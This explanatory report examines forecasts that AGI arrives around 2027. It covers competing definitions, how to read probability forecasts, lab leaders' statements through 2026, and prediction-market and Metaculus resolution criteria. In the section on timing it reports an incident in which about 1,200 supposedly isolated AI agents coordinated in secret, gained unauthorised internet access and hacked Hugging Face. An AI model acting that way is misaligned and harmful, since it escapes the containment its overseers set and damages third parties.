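# Forecasts of AGI by about 2027 and how to plan with them

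## What is being predicted and how to read a forecast

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that performs most cognitive work at or above human level. As of December 2026, several heads of AI laboratories have said that it could arrive around 2027. Traders on prediction markets price related questions by buying and selling contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. Other forecasters expect AGI much later. Governments and companies have to plan before anyone knows who is right.

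AGI dates are hard to compare because forecasters often have different events in mind and different degrees of confidence. Two forecasters whose dates are ten years apart may agree about the technology and disagree only about what "AGI" means.

### Why AGI has no agreed definition

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, quotes a 1997 definition of AGI from the field of international security. It describes systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can take over wherever an industrial or military operation would otherwise need human intelligence. Many other definitions have appeared since. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, says the field still has no clear framework for measuring how close it is to AGI.

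Most of the definitions that matter for forecasts concern economic work, human cognition or the automation of AI research.

OpenAI's charter contains the best-known economic definition of AGI: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This ties AGI to something people can observe in workplaces. But Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the policy institute RAND, that the wording does not settle which tasks qualify or what "most" means. If physical work counts, the date depends on robots as well as software.

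*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten equally weighted abilities, including reasoning, visual processing and long-term memory storage, and tests them with adapted versions of the tests psychologists use on people. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored 57% overall and zero on long-term memory storage. The paper says the score does not directly predict automation, so a system could do a good deal of paid work while falling well short of this definition, or meet the definition without being able to do much paid work.

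Another cognitive definition comes from Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who uses "minimal AGI" for an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically perform (The Decoder, *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*). He expects "full AGI", which could also do things like devise new scientific theories, three to six years later. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that people differ in ability, schooling and access to tools, so "human-level" has no precise meaning in any of these definitions until someone specifies which humans and which tasks.

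Definitions based on AI research don't require broad ability. Hendrycks and colleagues use "Recursive AI" for a system that can do the whole cycle of AI research and development without human input. They treat it as separate from AGI and say it could come before or after. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, forecasts when a narrower milestone will arrive. It calls this milestone the Automated Coder, an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

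There are reasons to expect this kind of automation early. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI research is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success. It adds that AI companies have a strong commercial motive to automate it and unmatched data on their own workflows. This milestone also affects every other forecast date, because an AI that speeds up AI research could make its successors arrive sooner.

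*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) uses several definitions of AGI to test the claim that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim passed only under a definition based on task performance. It failed under definitions based on psychological test profiles, levels of capability, and efficiency at learning new skills. Under the economic definition, the claim could not be judged without evidence that machines were replacing labour. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, so the exact tally deserves little weight. But the definitions measure different things, so some disagreement would remain however the claim was scored.

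More capable systems will not necessarily settle whether AGI has arrived. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that many definitions come from the companies that build the models, and Aguilera Briones adds that whoever sets the definition also determines when AGI can be declared, which affects valuations and regulation. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that he personally agreed. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that neither specified a definition or a test. In the same month, Musser wrote in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that AGI came several years ago by some older definitions, while by others AI systems still lack essential faculties. He says part of the confusion arises because generality and level of intelligence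 are separate dimensions. For example, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

The wording of a question can shift the forecast date by decades, even within one survey. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, was 2047. The median for full automation of labour was 2116. They give two explanations for the 69-year gap, which are in some tension. The first is that the questions differ in substance, because full automation would also require economic deployment. The second is a framing effect, in which people answer related questions differently depending on how they are worded. To the extent that framing causes the gap, it is evidence about the survey's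 wording rather than about AI.

### Three events behind one date

Even with the definition fixed, "AGI arrives" can refer to three events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish them: a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; it becomes part of widely used products or workflows; and it starts to measurably affect productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics. Typically, AI researchers forecast when the capability will exist, and economists forecast its effects. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right.

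It is unclear how long the gaps last. Productivity gains across US manufacturing came two to four decades after the first adoption of electric power, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sarma and colleagues cite both figures and warn against assuming that the historical gap will hold for AI, partly because very capable systems might help to deploy themselves. But user counts measure how quickly people try a product, while the electrification figure measures how long a technology took to raise an industry's productivity, so fast adoption is weak evidence of fast economic change. Chan and colleagues add that even generally superhuman systems would face delays, because scientists would still need time to run experiments, and companies would still have to build supply chains for specialised materials and comply with regulation.

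Outsiders may learn late that the capability exists. Chan and colleagues note that companies use the relevant systems internally first and could automate much of their own research without anyone outside seeing it. The AGI Society reports, for example, that OpenAI attributed its proposed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, to an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra, which it had just released.

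The three events need not come in order, at least in security. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI assigned roughly 1,200 internal agents to cybersecurity evaluations, each supposedly isolated from the rest. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, obtained unauthorised internet access and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. None of this required a customer to adopt anything, so a security agency has to plan from the date of the capability, while a labour ministry can watch deployment and expect some warning before jobs change.

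### Median, mode and cumulative probability

A careful forecaster spreads probability over many years. The table below shows an invented forecast, dated the start of 2026, of when AGI will first appear in a laboratory under one fixed definition.

| Year | Chance that AGI first appears in that year | Cumulative chance by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 18% | 28% |
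| 2028 | 14% | 42% |
| 2029 | 9% | 51% |
| Later (no single year above 9%) | 49% | 100% |

The mode is the most likely year, here 2027. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of having arrived. The cumulative column passes 50% during 2029, so the median is 2029. The two differ because the distribution has a long tail. No later year is as likely as 2027, but together the later years account for nearly half the total probability.

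An interval describes the spread of a forecast. An 80% interval leaves out the earliest 10% and the latest 10% of the probability. In the toy forecast, it begins at the end of 2026, and its end date depends on how the forecaster distributes the remaining 49%. If the cumulative chance reached 90% in 2045, the interval would run from 2026 to 2045. Neither the mode nor the median shows how wide that range is.

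Suppose a newspaper reports this forecast under the headline "AGI in 2027". The forecaster gives an 82% chance that AGI does not first appear in 2027 and a 72% chance that it has not appeared by the end of that year. Other newspapers could use the same table to print "AGI in 2029" or "28% chance of AGI by the end of 2027". The last headline is the most useful for anyone planning for 2027. The "AGI in 2027" headline also omits the definition, so readers don't learn that the forecast concerns a laboratory and not the economy.

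The numbers also change as time passes. If 2026 ends without AGI and the forecaster learns nothing else, the 10% for that year disappears and the remaining probabilities, which added up to 90%, grow in proportion so that they add up to 100%. The chance for 2027 rises from 18% to 20%. The cumulative chance by the end of 2029 falls from 51% to about 46%, so the median moves past 2029. A reporter could accurately write either that AGI has become more likely in 2027 or that the forecaster has pushed the median date back.

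This confusion has already happened with *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. While the group was writing it, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an "intelligence explosion", a dramatic speed-up of AI progress driven by AI itself, from 2027 to 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that the group kept the story centred on 2027 because that was still his mode and because changing it would have been annoying. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of a later post by the group, the *Guardian*, the *Washington Post* and the *Independent* then compared the old modes with new medians and so overstated how far the forecasts had moved.

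Titles can mislead in the other direction. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update by the AI Futures Project titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". On its own, that title gives a year without a probability, and it refers to an intelligence explosion, which by most definitions is not the same as AGI.

### Forecasts, targets, conditional statements and scenarios

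A forecast, in the strict sense, gives the probability that a defined event will happen by a stated date, and many statements about AGI that mention a year don't do this.

A company target is a statement of intent. Chan and colleagues say that frontier AI companies aim to automate AI research and development, and a company with that aim may well set a date for it. Readers can learn about the company's budgets and hiring from that date, but it may not be the one the company's own staff think most likely, because managers can reasonably choose an ambitious goal that they think they will probably miss.

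A conditional statement such as "this could happen by 2028, if the trend holds" gives no probabilities. To turn it into a forecast, a reader has to estimate the chance that the trend holds, the chance of the event if it does, and the chance of the event if it doesn't. Suppose the trend has a 60% chance of holding, and the event has an 80% chance if it holds and a 10% chance if it breaks. The overall probability is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 52%.

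Chan and colleagues give a forecast that depends heavily on its conditions. They discuss *r*, the returns to research effort, which compares the growth of an automated research workforce with the rising difficulty of new discoveries. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. They cite estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. They calculate that if *r* stayed at those levels after full automation and no other bottleneck emerged, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. This result assumes full automation, so it doesn't predict when AGI will arrive. They also mention that some extrapolations suggest AI will automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028, but they call those extrapolations tentative.

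Scenarios are stories about how events might unfold. In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author of the scenario, says the group wrote it because there were no good scenarios that played events all the way through. Such detail helps readers spot consequences they would otherwise miss, but every added detail makes the complete story less likely to come true exactly as written. A scenario need not describe what its authors expect. The AI Futures Project calls its later work, *AI 2040: Plan A*, "a recommendation, not a prediction". In that story, the US and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks), and it arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

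A planner can also use an early date without believing it, by running a stress test to see whether a plan or institution would hold up if AGI arrived then. The planner only has to accept that the date is plausible and the consequences would be serious, without estimating how likely it is.

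## What AI lab leaders say about 2027

Several heads of AI labs have named dates close to 2027. They seldom give probabilities, and news reports often leave out their hedges or change the terms they used. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, mentions 2027 most often.

### Dario Amodei and Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dislikes the term AGI and prefers "powerful AI", which he defined in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He means a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything on a computer that a remote worker can, and can work alone on tasks lasting days or weeks. It has no body, though it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The hardware that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses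 in a datacenter". This bar is far higher than in most definitions of AGI, so a system that matches a well-educated adult at every cognitive task could still fall well short of it.

Amodei wrote in the same essay that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but could also take much longer. He then set timing aside to discuss the five to ten years after its arrival. In his definition, he gives 2027 as the approximate date by which projected computing clusters would be large enough to run the millions of copies. That is a projection about hardware, not about whether the software will be good enough.

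Other writers have overstated Amodei's prediction. His essay gave 2026 as an early possibility for powerful AI, but Lockwood, who keeps a list of AGI predictions on a personal website, cites it as evidence that Amodei expects superintelligence as early as 2026.

He was just as cautious at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, this time about when AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything. Slashdot quotes him as saying that he didn't know whether it would be 2027 and that it could plausibly take longer, though not "a whole bunch longer". The Express Tribune (2025) reported the remarks as a prediction that this could happen within two to three years, that is, by early 2028.

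On 6 March 2025, Anthropic sent recommendations to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was preparing a national AI plan. Anthropic (2025) wrote that, based on current research trajectories, powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". It also loosened the definition slightly. The systems now had to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners, but they no longer had to run as millions of copies or work at superhuman speed.

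On its website, Anthropic described the same forecast differently, writing that it *expected* powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 and crediting this to Amodei's essay. The filing's "as soon as" marks the early end of a range, so a forecaster could use it for a date with a 10% chance, while "we expect" suggests a date near the middle. The filing also contained a much firmer claim, that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. All three statements are consistent if Anthropic thought powerful AI was possible by late 2026, fairly likely by 2027 and close to certain by early 2029, but it gave no probabilities for any of them.

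In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei repeated his 2024 definition of powerful AI. He saw "a decent chance" that it would arrive within one to two years and "a very strong chance" that it would arrive in the next few years, but wrote that it could also be considerably further out. One to two years from the essay is January 2027 to January 2028.

In the same essay, Amodei asked readers to suppose that a country of 50 million geniuses appeared somewhere in the world in about 2027, and to consider what a national security adviser should worry about. He used the year as an assumption, as a planner does in a stress test, but readers could easily mistake it for a forecast.

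In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Dario Amodei put the chance of a "country of geniuses" within ten years at 90%. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying in the same conversation that he really believed it could happen in one to two years. The 90% figure is easier to use, but it covers the period to early 2036, so readers can infer very little about 2027 from it.

Patel also asked why Anthropic wasn't buying more computing power if the technology was so close. Amodei says the capability may be a year or two away, but he replied that he was less sure how many years would pass before the revenue arrived. He won't risk Anthropic on customers paying for the technology that soon, and Fortune reports his view that even a slight miscalculation could ruin the company.

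In his next dated statement, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws, the observed tendency of AI to improve predictably with more computing power, continued for "only a year or two longer". That would mean mid-2027 to mid-2028. "Likely" is stronger than January's "decent chance", but it applies only if the trend holds.

In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, or between March and September 2027, a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This may be his most specific warning about 2027, but it concerns one dangerous capability, and a swarm could do such damage without being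 able to write a good novel or run a laboratory.

In the same essay he called for companies to slow down. He thought that even "an extra year or two" before models reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risks, if researchers used the time well. Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, and proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors without human help. If governments adopted such limits, powerful AI might arrive later than he forecast even if he was right about the technology.

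In a November video for investors ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing, Amodei also predicted that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be gone in less than a decade, according to Financial Express' *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’*. If the work takes at least five years after powerful AI arrives, as his 2024 essay suggested, powerful AI would have to arrive by about 2031, so the prediction doesn't commit him to 2027.

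### Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki at OpenAI

OpenAI's best-known dates are targets for automating its own research. Under chief executive Sam Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company set a goal of having an AI research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

These targets cover only AI research, so OpenAI could meet both without having built AGI as its charter defines it. They are also goals rather than forecasts, and the target date for the automated researcher is after 2027.

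Earlier statements from OpenAI were vaguer. According to Lockwood, the company said in May 2023 that superintelligence might be achievable within ten years. Altman later told Garry Tan, head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, that "we basically know what to go do" to achieve AGI, but he attached no date to that claim. ITC.ua (2025), a Ukrainian technology site, reported in passing in January 2025 that Altman and Elon Musk both believed AI could surpass humans as early as 2025. The report is second-hand and does not explain what "surpass" means, so it deserves little weight.

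Altman also called for a slower pace in September 2026. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as agreeing with Amodei and saying that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI in recent weeks. Like Amodei, he is now asking to delay the progress that his own company's targets are based on.

### Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg at Google DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has moved his date further than any other leader here. According to Lockwood's list, he said AGI would start to emerge between 2030 and 2035. In December 2025, he told Axios that it could still be five to ten years away, almost the same range, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. By May 2026, he was suggesting about 2030, or possibly sooner. In an October 2026 interview with *The Wall Street Journal Magazine*, he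 said two to three years and added, "I'm updating nearer and nearer."

In the ten months between the December and October statements, the start of his range moved from late 2030 to late 2028, and the end moved from late 2035 to late 2029. The range shrank from five years to one, so he has become more confident as well as more optimistic about speed. The Tom's Guide headline uses only the start of the new range.

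The overall direction of his estimates is clear, but the steps in between are less certain. The Free Press Journal notes that the October profile gave his earlier 2026 estimate as three to five years, while other outlets cite longer windows from Davos and from a summit in India in February. Some of these differences may come from how interviewers phrased the question.

Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. To test for it, he has proposed training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and checking whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Very few people could pass that test, so by "human-level" he means the best that human minds have done. In April 2026 he said that current systems don't keep learning from new experience, lose track of information over long tasks, and reason inconsistently, so that a system can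 solve a hard mathematics problem and then make a basic mistake. He expects AGI only once researchers have fixed these problems, so his October date implies that they will do so within about three years.

Tom's Guide attributes part of his growing confidence to progress with agents, AI systems that carry out multistep tasks and use tools. It also says he acknowledged that some of his urgent language was meant to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. That motive is relevant when quoting phrases like "it's soon", though it doesn't show that he disbelieves his dates.

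His colleague Shane Legg has barely changed his forecast. He has long given a 50% chance of minimal AGI, roughly the level of a typical person, by 2028. This is one of the few forecasts from a lab leader with a defined event, a date and a probability.

The two men give similar dates for different events. If minimal AGI arrived in 2028, the gap Legg expects would put full AGI between 2031 and 2034. Hassabis's general relativity test is much closer to Legg's full AGI, which could devise new scientific theories, so Hassabis now expects the harder event at least a year or two earlier than Legg does.

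### Elon Musk, Jensen Huang and Mark Zuckerberg

In September 2026, Musk, who leads the AI company xAI, backed Amodei's call to slow down. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* gives his whole response as "Dario is right" and notes that this endorses the argument without outlining a policy. It also doesn't indicate when he expects AGI, since someone could agree that AI is advancing too fast for safety work to keep up and still expect AGI at almost any time in the next decade.

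That same month, Jensen Huang claimed that AGI had arrived. Huang runs Nvidia, which supplies the chips that AI labs use to train and run their models, but he does not lead a lab himself. His claim describes the present rather than predicting a date, and without a definition of AGI it can't be compared with Amodei's or Hassabis's dates.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has said that agents advanced more slowly than he expected. Agents matter to the other leaders' forecasts, since powerful AI as Amodei describes it has to work alone for days or weeks. But without knowing how fast Zuckerberg expected agents to improve, a reader can't infer a date for AGI from his remark. Agents might fall short of a very ambitious product plan and still be improving quickly.

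### Where the dates now stand

The table gives each leader's latest position. The date ranges in brackets count forward from the month of the statement.

| Leader | Event | Latest position | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Powerful AI | Likely if scaling laws hold for a year or two longer (mid-2027 to mid-2028); June 2026 | Slightly later |
| Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | Company target of March 2028 | None stated |
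| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | AGI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years (late 2028 to late 2029); October 2026 | Much earlier |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | Minimal AGI | 50% chance by 2028 | Little change |
| Elon Musk, xAI | None specified | Supports slowing down; September 2026 | Unclear |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia (chip supplier) | AGI, undefined | Already here; September 2026 | Does not apply |
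| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Progress of AI agents | Slower than he expected | Does not apply |

Amodei and Anthropic name 2027, though their current range extends well into 2028. Hassabis's statements and OpenAI's target point to 2028 or later. Legg's forecast allows for 2027, but none of these statements includes a separate probability for that year.

Amodei's date has slipped, which is easy to miss because his wording has hardly changed. He wrote "as early as 2026" in October 2024, and "late 2026 or 2027" appeared in the March 2025 filing. In January 2026 he used "one to two years", which meant January 2028 at the latest, and a similar phrase in June extended that to mid-2028. These statements don't prove that he has changed his mind, because they differ in strength, and a date that is merely possible should come before one that is likely. Still, a planner who hears "one to two years" again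 in 2027 should notice that the window has moved.

Meanwhile, the early ends of Amodei's and Hassabis's forecast ranges have moved from about four years apart at the end of 2025 to a little over one year apart now. That could mean that the evidence has become clearer, but "agreement on a number doesn't prove it right" (Free Press Journal). Both men watch the same models and competitors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two forecasters working separately.

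### The leaders' case for early dates

Amodei has set out the argument most fully, starting with the trend in AI progress. He and Anthropic's other founders were among the first to document the scaling laws. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that public opinion swings every few months between believing AI has hit a wall and getting excited about a breakthrough, while AI keeps improving smoothly. He points out that AI had struggled with primary-school arithmetic three years earlier, but by January 2026 it was starting to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems, and some of the strongest engineers he knew had handed over almost all their coding to it. If the trend continues, he argues, AI will be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years.

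He accepts that the trend might not continue but says a decade of evidence supports it. He told Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, plus or minus a year or two. That is a good record for forecasting general progress, but it isn't accurate enough for picking a single year, because an error of a year or two is as large as the whole window he now gives for powerful AI.

A bigger difficulty is that scaling laws describe only the skills that researchers know how to measure. Amodei said in the Patel interview that AI learns most easily where someone can check the answer, and that much valuable work has no answer that anyone can check quickly. He thinks models already apply plenty of what they learn to such work. Hassabis's list of missing abilities suggests that a model could also keep improving on mathematics and coding tests and still be unable to learn a job over several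 months as a new employee does. Whether the trend leads to powerful AI by 2028 depends heavily on whether larger models gain this ability or someone has to invent a new method.

Amodei thinks extrapolation may underestimate the speed of progress because AI now does some of the work of building AI. In January 2026 he wrote that this was already speeding up Anthropic substantially, and that one generation of AI might be able to build the next on its own in only one to two years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes the same case using the company's own data, but cautions that "we are not there yet" and that recursive self-improvement is not inevitable. By November, Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that each version of Claude directly accelerates the development of the next, and that Claude had written over 90% of contributions to its code in September, according to Tahiti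 Infos' report on Amodei's denial that he wants to cede human free will to AI (2026).

A feedback loop like this would be a good reason to expect earlier dates than the old trend implies. But AI can write a large share of the code while speeding up research by much less. If coding takes up half of a research project, even instant coding only halves the project's length, because people still have to choose the experiments, wait for them to run and interpret the results. The argument for 2027 depends on AI taking over much of that other work as well.

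The leaders have also seen models that the public has not. Amodei wrote in January that he could "feel the pace of progress" from watching five years of it inside Anthropic and seeing how the next few months of models were shaping up. Axios reported in November, in an article that Ya Libnan (2026) republished, that people inside Anthropic believe superintelligent AI will arrive soon. It also reported widespread concern among staff at Anthropic and OpenAI that internal models are advancing too rapidly to release safely. Axios relied on unnamed sources and did not say how soon they expect superintelligence.

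Outsiders can't check what lab leaders see in unreleased models, but it bears directly on 2027. A model in training now may come out within months, so someone who has seen it knows something about early next year. That knowledge helps much less with 2029, which depends on models nobody has built. Hassabis's forecast is a problem for anyone who relies on inside knowledge to argue for 2027, because he can see Google's unreleased models and still says 2028 or 2029. He gives those dates even after bringing his forecast forward by years.

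## What prediction markets and forecasting platforms say

Prediction markets and forecasting platforms publish the probabilities that lab leaders usually leave out, and they specify in advance what will settle each question. These resolution criteria are often narrower than the question's title suggests. For example, the main real-money contracts on AGI depend on whether a company *says* it has built AGI, and the most quoted forecasts depend on whether one system passes a short list of tests.

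### How each platform produces its number

On Kalshi and Polymarket, the two biggest prediction markets, traders use real money to buy "Yes" or "No" shares in an event, and each share on the correct side pays $1 at the end. Polymarket's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* gives the example of a "Yes" share at 14 cents, which implies a 14% chance. Someone who thinks the true chance is 20% would expect to gain 6 cents on average by buying that share, while someone who thinks it is 10% would expect to gain by buying "No" at 86 cents. The price stops moving when neither side wants to trade further, so traders who stake more money have more influence on it.

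Kalshi and Polymarket settle their contracts differently. Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange, decides outcomes itself using a list of sources. On Polymarket, an approved user proposes the outcome, which stands unless someone challenges it. Holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA vote on disputes.

Manifold works similarly, but its traders bet a play currency called mana. Any user can write a question, and the author normally judges the result. Some of the traders are AI systems. In February 2026 an account on one of Manifold's AGI markets described itself as three copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 trading without supervision. It argued that its inability to learn from experience, except by writing notes to itself, was evidence against AGI by 2027.

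Metaculus is a forecasting platform rather than a market, because nobody there buys or sells anything. On a question about a date, each forecaster spreads probability over the possible dates. Metaculus combines these forecasts into one distribution, giving recent ones more weight, and publishes the median. It also scores forecasters on accuracy, which, as The Decoder points out, gives them a reason to update their forecasts. The range shown beside a median covers only the middle half of the probability, with a quarter falling before the range and a quarter after it.

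### Contracts that pay on an announcement

Kalshi's broadest AGI series pays if any company officially announces that it has achieved AGI before a stated date. Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, a page from a cryptocurrency wallet that offers the contracts, reproduces the rules. The company must state explicitly that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI. Phrases such as "AGI-like", "AGI-level" and "near-AGI" do not count. Kalshi can verify the announcement from the company, US securities filings or 19 listed news organisations. A private company qualifies if at least two of those organisations have covered its funding or profile.

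These rules don't require any test of the AI. If a start-up with a little press coverage declared its ordinary chatbot to be AGI, it seems "Yes" would win. "Yes" would lose if a laboratory built AGI but kept it secret or called it something else. Anthropic might use another name, since Amodei avoids the term AGI.

Companies can also have legal and commercial reasons to claim, or avoid claiming, that they have achieved AGI. In early 2025, for example, Microsoft reportedly stood to lose access to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI.

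Jensen Huang's claim in September 2026 that AGI had arrived shows how much the outcome of these contracts depends on who makes the claim. Kalshi's wording requires a company to say that it has achieved AGI itself, but Huang credited OpenAI's model, according to Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. Greg Brockman agreed only in a personal capacity, and OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution on the day of Huang's post, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). One official sentence from OpenAI making the same claim about its model would probably have settled the contracts as "Yes".

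In June 2026, Kalshi's traders gave a 64% chance that a company would announce before January 2029 that it had achieved AGI, a 71% chance before January 2030 and a 73% chance before January 2031. On 28 March, the same contracts were at 56%, 57% and 62%, according to PredictMarketCap's *Will any company announce that it has achieved Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2026).

Kalshi has a separate series that pays if OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* gives the April 2026 prices as 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030.

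On 3 June 2026, Polymarket's contract on whether OpenAI will announce AGI before 2027 stood at 12%, and ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* put the total traded since the contract opened at $78,000. That is very little for such a prominent question. By comparison, The Information reported in late 2025 that bets on OpenAI's latest model had reached nearly $10 million in a week.

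Polymarket relies mainly on official information from OpenAI, but it also accepts a consensus of credible reporting. The 2025 version of its contract counted a statement by "an official representative" of the company, so traders could argue over whether a president giving his personal opinion qualifies.

That 2025 contract attracted more money, about $358,000, according to Struct, a site that displays Polymarket trades. Early in the year, Polymarket gave a 27% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI by 31 December, and Kalshi gave 24%. "Yes" shares later sold for a tenth of a cent. By the end of 2025, both markets gave an 11% to 15% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI in 2026.

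The contracts for 2026 now have less than four weeks to run. In the spring and summer, OpenAI had many more months left to make an announcement, so prices from then are poor estimates for December.

### Manifold's yearly markets

Traders in Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2027?* are betting on something closer to AGI itself: a system that can in theory do any intellectual task a human can, including planning, abstract thought and learning quickly from experience. Someone must both create the system and announce it publicly before the deadline. The market is part of a series with one for each year up to 2048.

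This is closer to what most people mean by AGI, but it leaves a lot to the judge's discretion. One trader complained that the criteria do not specify whether "human" means an average person or the best one. In November 2025 a moderator tied the series to another Manifold market on the year AGI arrives. If that market resolves "No" for a given year and all earlier years, the series' market for that year also resolves "No". If it resolves "Yes", the moderators examine the details.

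In February 2026 Manifold's market for AGI before 2027 stood at 5%, with 302 traders and about 230,000 mana in trades. Around the same time, the chance of OpenAI alone announcing AGI in 2026 was more than twice that on the real-money markets. The two prices are compatible if traders thought OpenAI might make a claim that Manifold's moderators would reject.

Manifold's forecasts moved much later during 2025. Early that year, its yearly markets gave AGI a 14% chance of arriving before 2026, 47% before 2028 and 57% before 2029, which put the median in 2028. By late 2025, The Information reported that the median among Manifold's traders was 2036. It may have used a different Manifold market, in which case part of the eight-year shift would come from differences in how the questions were worded.

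Traders discussing the 2027 market offered two explanations for its fall. One said that excitement over o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, had faded once people used the models that followed. Another pointed out that the market's creator had left, so moderators would decide the result and would probably be stricter. If the second trader was right, some of the fall was unrelated to AI.

### The tests behind the Metaculus questions

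Metaculus has two main AGI questions. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, set the easier one. It requires a single system that can do all of the following:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person in conversation, at the level needed for the silver award of the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot competition;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to;
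- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be unified, so a developer can't just connect a chatbot to a separate game-playing program. In a related Manifold market, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet "No" because of this requirement and the Atari game. Developers may also be unable to show that the training data included fewer than ten SAT exams, because they train large models on huge collections of web text. Somebody still has to run the tests, too. A very capable system could therefore miss this definition for reasons unrelated to its ability.

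The harder question, on the "first general AI system", has four different tests. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces the first two in detail. The system must:

- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges ask difficult questions designed to expose it;
- control suitable robotic hardware well enough to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from human-readable instructions;
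- average at least 90% on a broad set of academic questions known as MMLU, with at least 75% in every subject;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in a programming test called APPS, with one attempt at each.

The Turing test and the model car each require only one successful demonstration. Because of the car, an AI that could do every desk job would still fail this question if robotics lagged behind. A system could also pass without being able to do every desk job, since none of the tests requires it to hold down a job for a month or carry out original research. So neither question measures AGI as this report uses the term, and the harder one isn't simply a stricter version of the report's definition.

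### How the Metaculus medians have moved

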